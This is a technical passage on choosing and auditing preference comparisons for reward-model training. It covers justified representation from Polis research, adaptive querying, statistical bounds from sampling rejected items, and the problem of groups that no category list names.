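A developer can require that any sufficiently large group with a shared view be represented, without listing the groups in advance. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) studies this goal for Polis, a platform where people write comments on a public issue and vote on each other's. If 51% of people agree with one set of comments and 49% with another, a list of the most popular comments may come entirely from the first set, leaving the 49% unrepresented.

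The basic standard is justified representation. If n people take part and the list has room for k comments, then in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same comment, at least one person must approve of something on the list. With 1,000 people and ten places, this protects any group of 100 that shares a view, whether or not anyone has a name for the group. The protection is modest, since one satisfied member is enough and a group of 50 gets no guarantee.

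Nobody votes on every comment. In a Polis discussion of ride-sharing in Taiwan, people submitted 197 comments, and the average participant voted on fewer than 11. Suppose half of the participants approve only of comment 1, and the other half approve only of comments 2 and 3. A fair list of two comments must include comment 1. But each comment has 50% approval, so the platform cannot tell from approval totals that comments 2 and 3 have the same supporters. To learn that, it has to ask the same person about more than one comment.

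Halpern and colleagues prove that if the platform must decide in advance which comments to show together, then for some list lengths the number of queries it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of comments. Their adaptive method keeps a provisional list and shows it to new participants along with some other comments. It then swaps in the comment that most raises the list's average score, where each person gives the list 1 point for the first comment they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. In the example, a list of comments 2 and 3 gets 1.5 points from half of the people and none from the rest, for an average of 0.75. A list of comments 1 and 2 gets one point from everyone, for a higher average of 1.

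Adaptive selection makes fair representation practical here, because early votes show which comments to ask about together. The proven bound on the number of queries still grows with the sixth power of the list's length, so it is large even for a list of ten comments. In tests on data from Polis and Reddit, however, a version that reuses votes found approximately fair lists even though each person voted on only a small fraction of the comments.

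A developer could use the same idea to choose which responses enter the pool. If a prompt has thirty possible responses and the pool has room for four, the standard would protect any quarter of annotators who agree on an acceptable one. It would not specify how to train a reward model on the resulting comparisons, and a single set of scores could still average the groups together.

### Auditing the selected set

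To check whether a repair has worked, a developer needs records from the selection loop. The most useful is each comparison's inclusion probability in each round, along with its score and the version of the model that produced the score. These probabilities show which comparisons had no chance of being labeled and allow the developer to reweight the others. The developer also has to keep the rejected comparisons so that an audit can compare them with the selected set.

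The next check compares the selection with the pool and requires no new preference labels. Suppose a rule selects 20,000 comparisons from a pool of 200,000, and 1% of the pool concerns medical advice. A random selection of that size would include about 200 medical comparisons, with a standard deviation of about 13. If the rule selected only 120, chance would not plausibly explain the shortfall. The developer can make the same check for languages, clusters, response lengths and the models that wrote the responses. Melikidze and colleagues used a similar check to find that InfoMax favoured smaller and older models.

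Even when the proportions match, the selected set may lack the distinctions that matter. It might include 200 medical comparisons in which one answer is plainly worse, but none in which the deciding error is a wrong dose. To find such losses, someone has to examine a random sample of the rejected comparisons.

In *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) calculate what one can conclude from a random sample of the items a selection rule rejects. They prove that one cannot tell how much the rule missed from labels on the selected set alone, because those labels would be the same if every rejected item were relevant. In their main example, a rule selects 30,000 of 100,000 items. An auditor examines 300 of the 70,000 rejected items at random and finds no relevant ones.

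If a fraction q of the rejected items were relevant, the chance of finding none would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 2.5% when q is 1.22%, so the auditor can say with 97.5% confidence that q is no higher. Since the rejected items are 70% of the pool, the missed items make up at most 0.7 × 1.22%, or about 0.86%, of the whole pool. An exact calculation for sampling without replacement lowers the limit slightly, and the limit rises quickly if the auditor finds anything:

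| Relevant items found among 300 | Most that the rule could have missed | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 853 | 0.85% |
| 1 | 1,287 | 1.29% |
| 2 | 1,668 | 1.67% |

A limit of 0.85% is weak evidence about a rare distinction. Suppose only 100 comparisons in the pool involve signs of psychosis and the rule rejected all of them. A random sample of 300 rejected comparisons would still contain none of them 65% of the time. To show that the rule missed fewer than ten, with the same confidence as the 0.85% limit, the auditor would have to examine about 21,600 rejected comparisons and find none. A cleverer procedure would still need a large sample, because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's lower bound implies that any valid audit that always passes when nothing is missing must examine at least 6,800 comparisons on average.

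The auditor can also estimate what share of all relevant items the rule selected. In the same example, the auditor examines 500 of the selected items and finds that 100 are relevant. The selected set then contains at least 4,983 relevant items, so the rule selected at least 4,983 out of 5,836, or 85%, with 95% confidence for the two limits together. This share is often the better figure to report, because it is not high merely when the distinction is rare.

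Sampling only rejected items takes fewer labels than sampling the whole pool, but the saving shrinks as the rule rejects more. In the example, a whole-pool sample would need 431 labels instead of 300 to give the same limit. If the rule rejects 90% of the pool, as many preference pipelines might, a whole-pool sample needs only about 11% more. A reserved random share can then serve as the audit with few extra labels.

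However, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the developer to fix both the selection rule and the audit plan before anyone looks at the audit labels, so that those labels can't influence the rule being tested. If the audit reveals a gap, the developer can use its labels to improve the rule, but needs a fresh sample to test the new version. In a selection loop, this means either holding the audit labels back until the last round or drawing a new sample afterwards.

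The audit also relies on its judges recognising relevant cases. If they notice only 80% of them, the limit of 0.86% rises to 1.07%. For preference data, the judges have to decide both which response is better and whether the comparison depends on the distinction. It may take a physicist to notice a one-word error about quantum mechanics. If a preference is specific to a minority, the auditor needs answers from its members.

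### Groups that nobody thought to define

Quotas and worst-group rules can protect only the categories someone has listed. Hassan and Alikhani examined an error from a hate speech dataset that had labels for people of colour, Jews, Muslims and several other targets, but none for Asians. Annotators had filed a racist sentence about Asians under "Other", and the classifier put it under people of colour. A quota for each category would not have guaranteed any labelled examples of racism against Asians, and measuring accuracy by category would not have revealed a shortage.

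Clustering and BAL-PM's bonus can work without naming groups, but only if the embeddings separate them. If messages from people caring for a dying relative look like ordinary requests for household advice, the embeddings may scatter them across several clusters. Justified representation also needs no list of groups, but it works only for groups that are large enough and approve of a response in the pool.

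Choosing comparisons at random requires neither categories nor embeddings. Each kind of comparison, including kinds nobody has thought of, appears in proportion to its share of the pool. If the developer also chooses annotators at random, the same is true of each kind of annotator. But neither sample can include prompts or people that were never available.

Someone still has to notice what the errors have in common. Suppose a reward model makes 100 errors on 1,000 random comparisons, and eight of the errors involve people caring for a dying relative. The labels show only that the model chose the wrong response. A person who reads all 100 errors might see what those eight share and add the category to the next audit. If such cases were one-eighth as common, that person would have only one error to notice.
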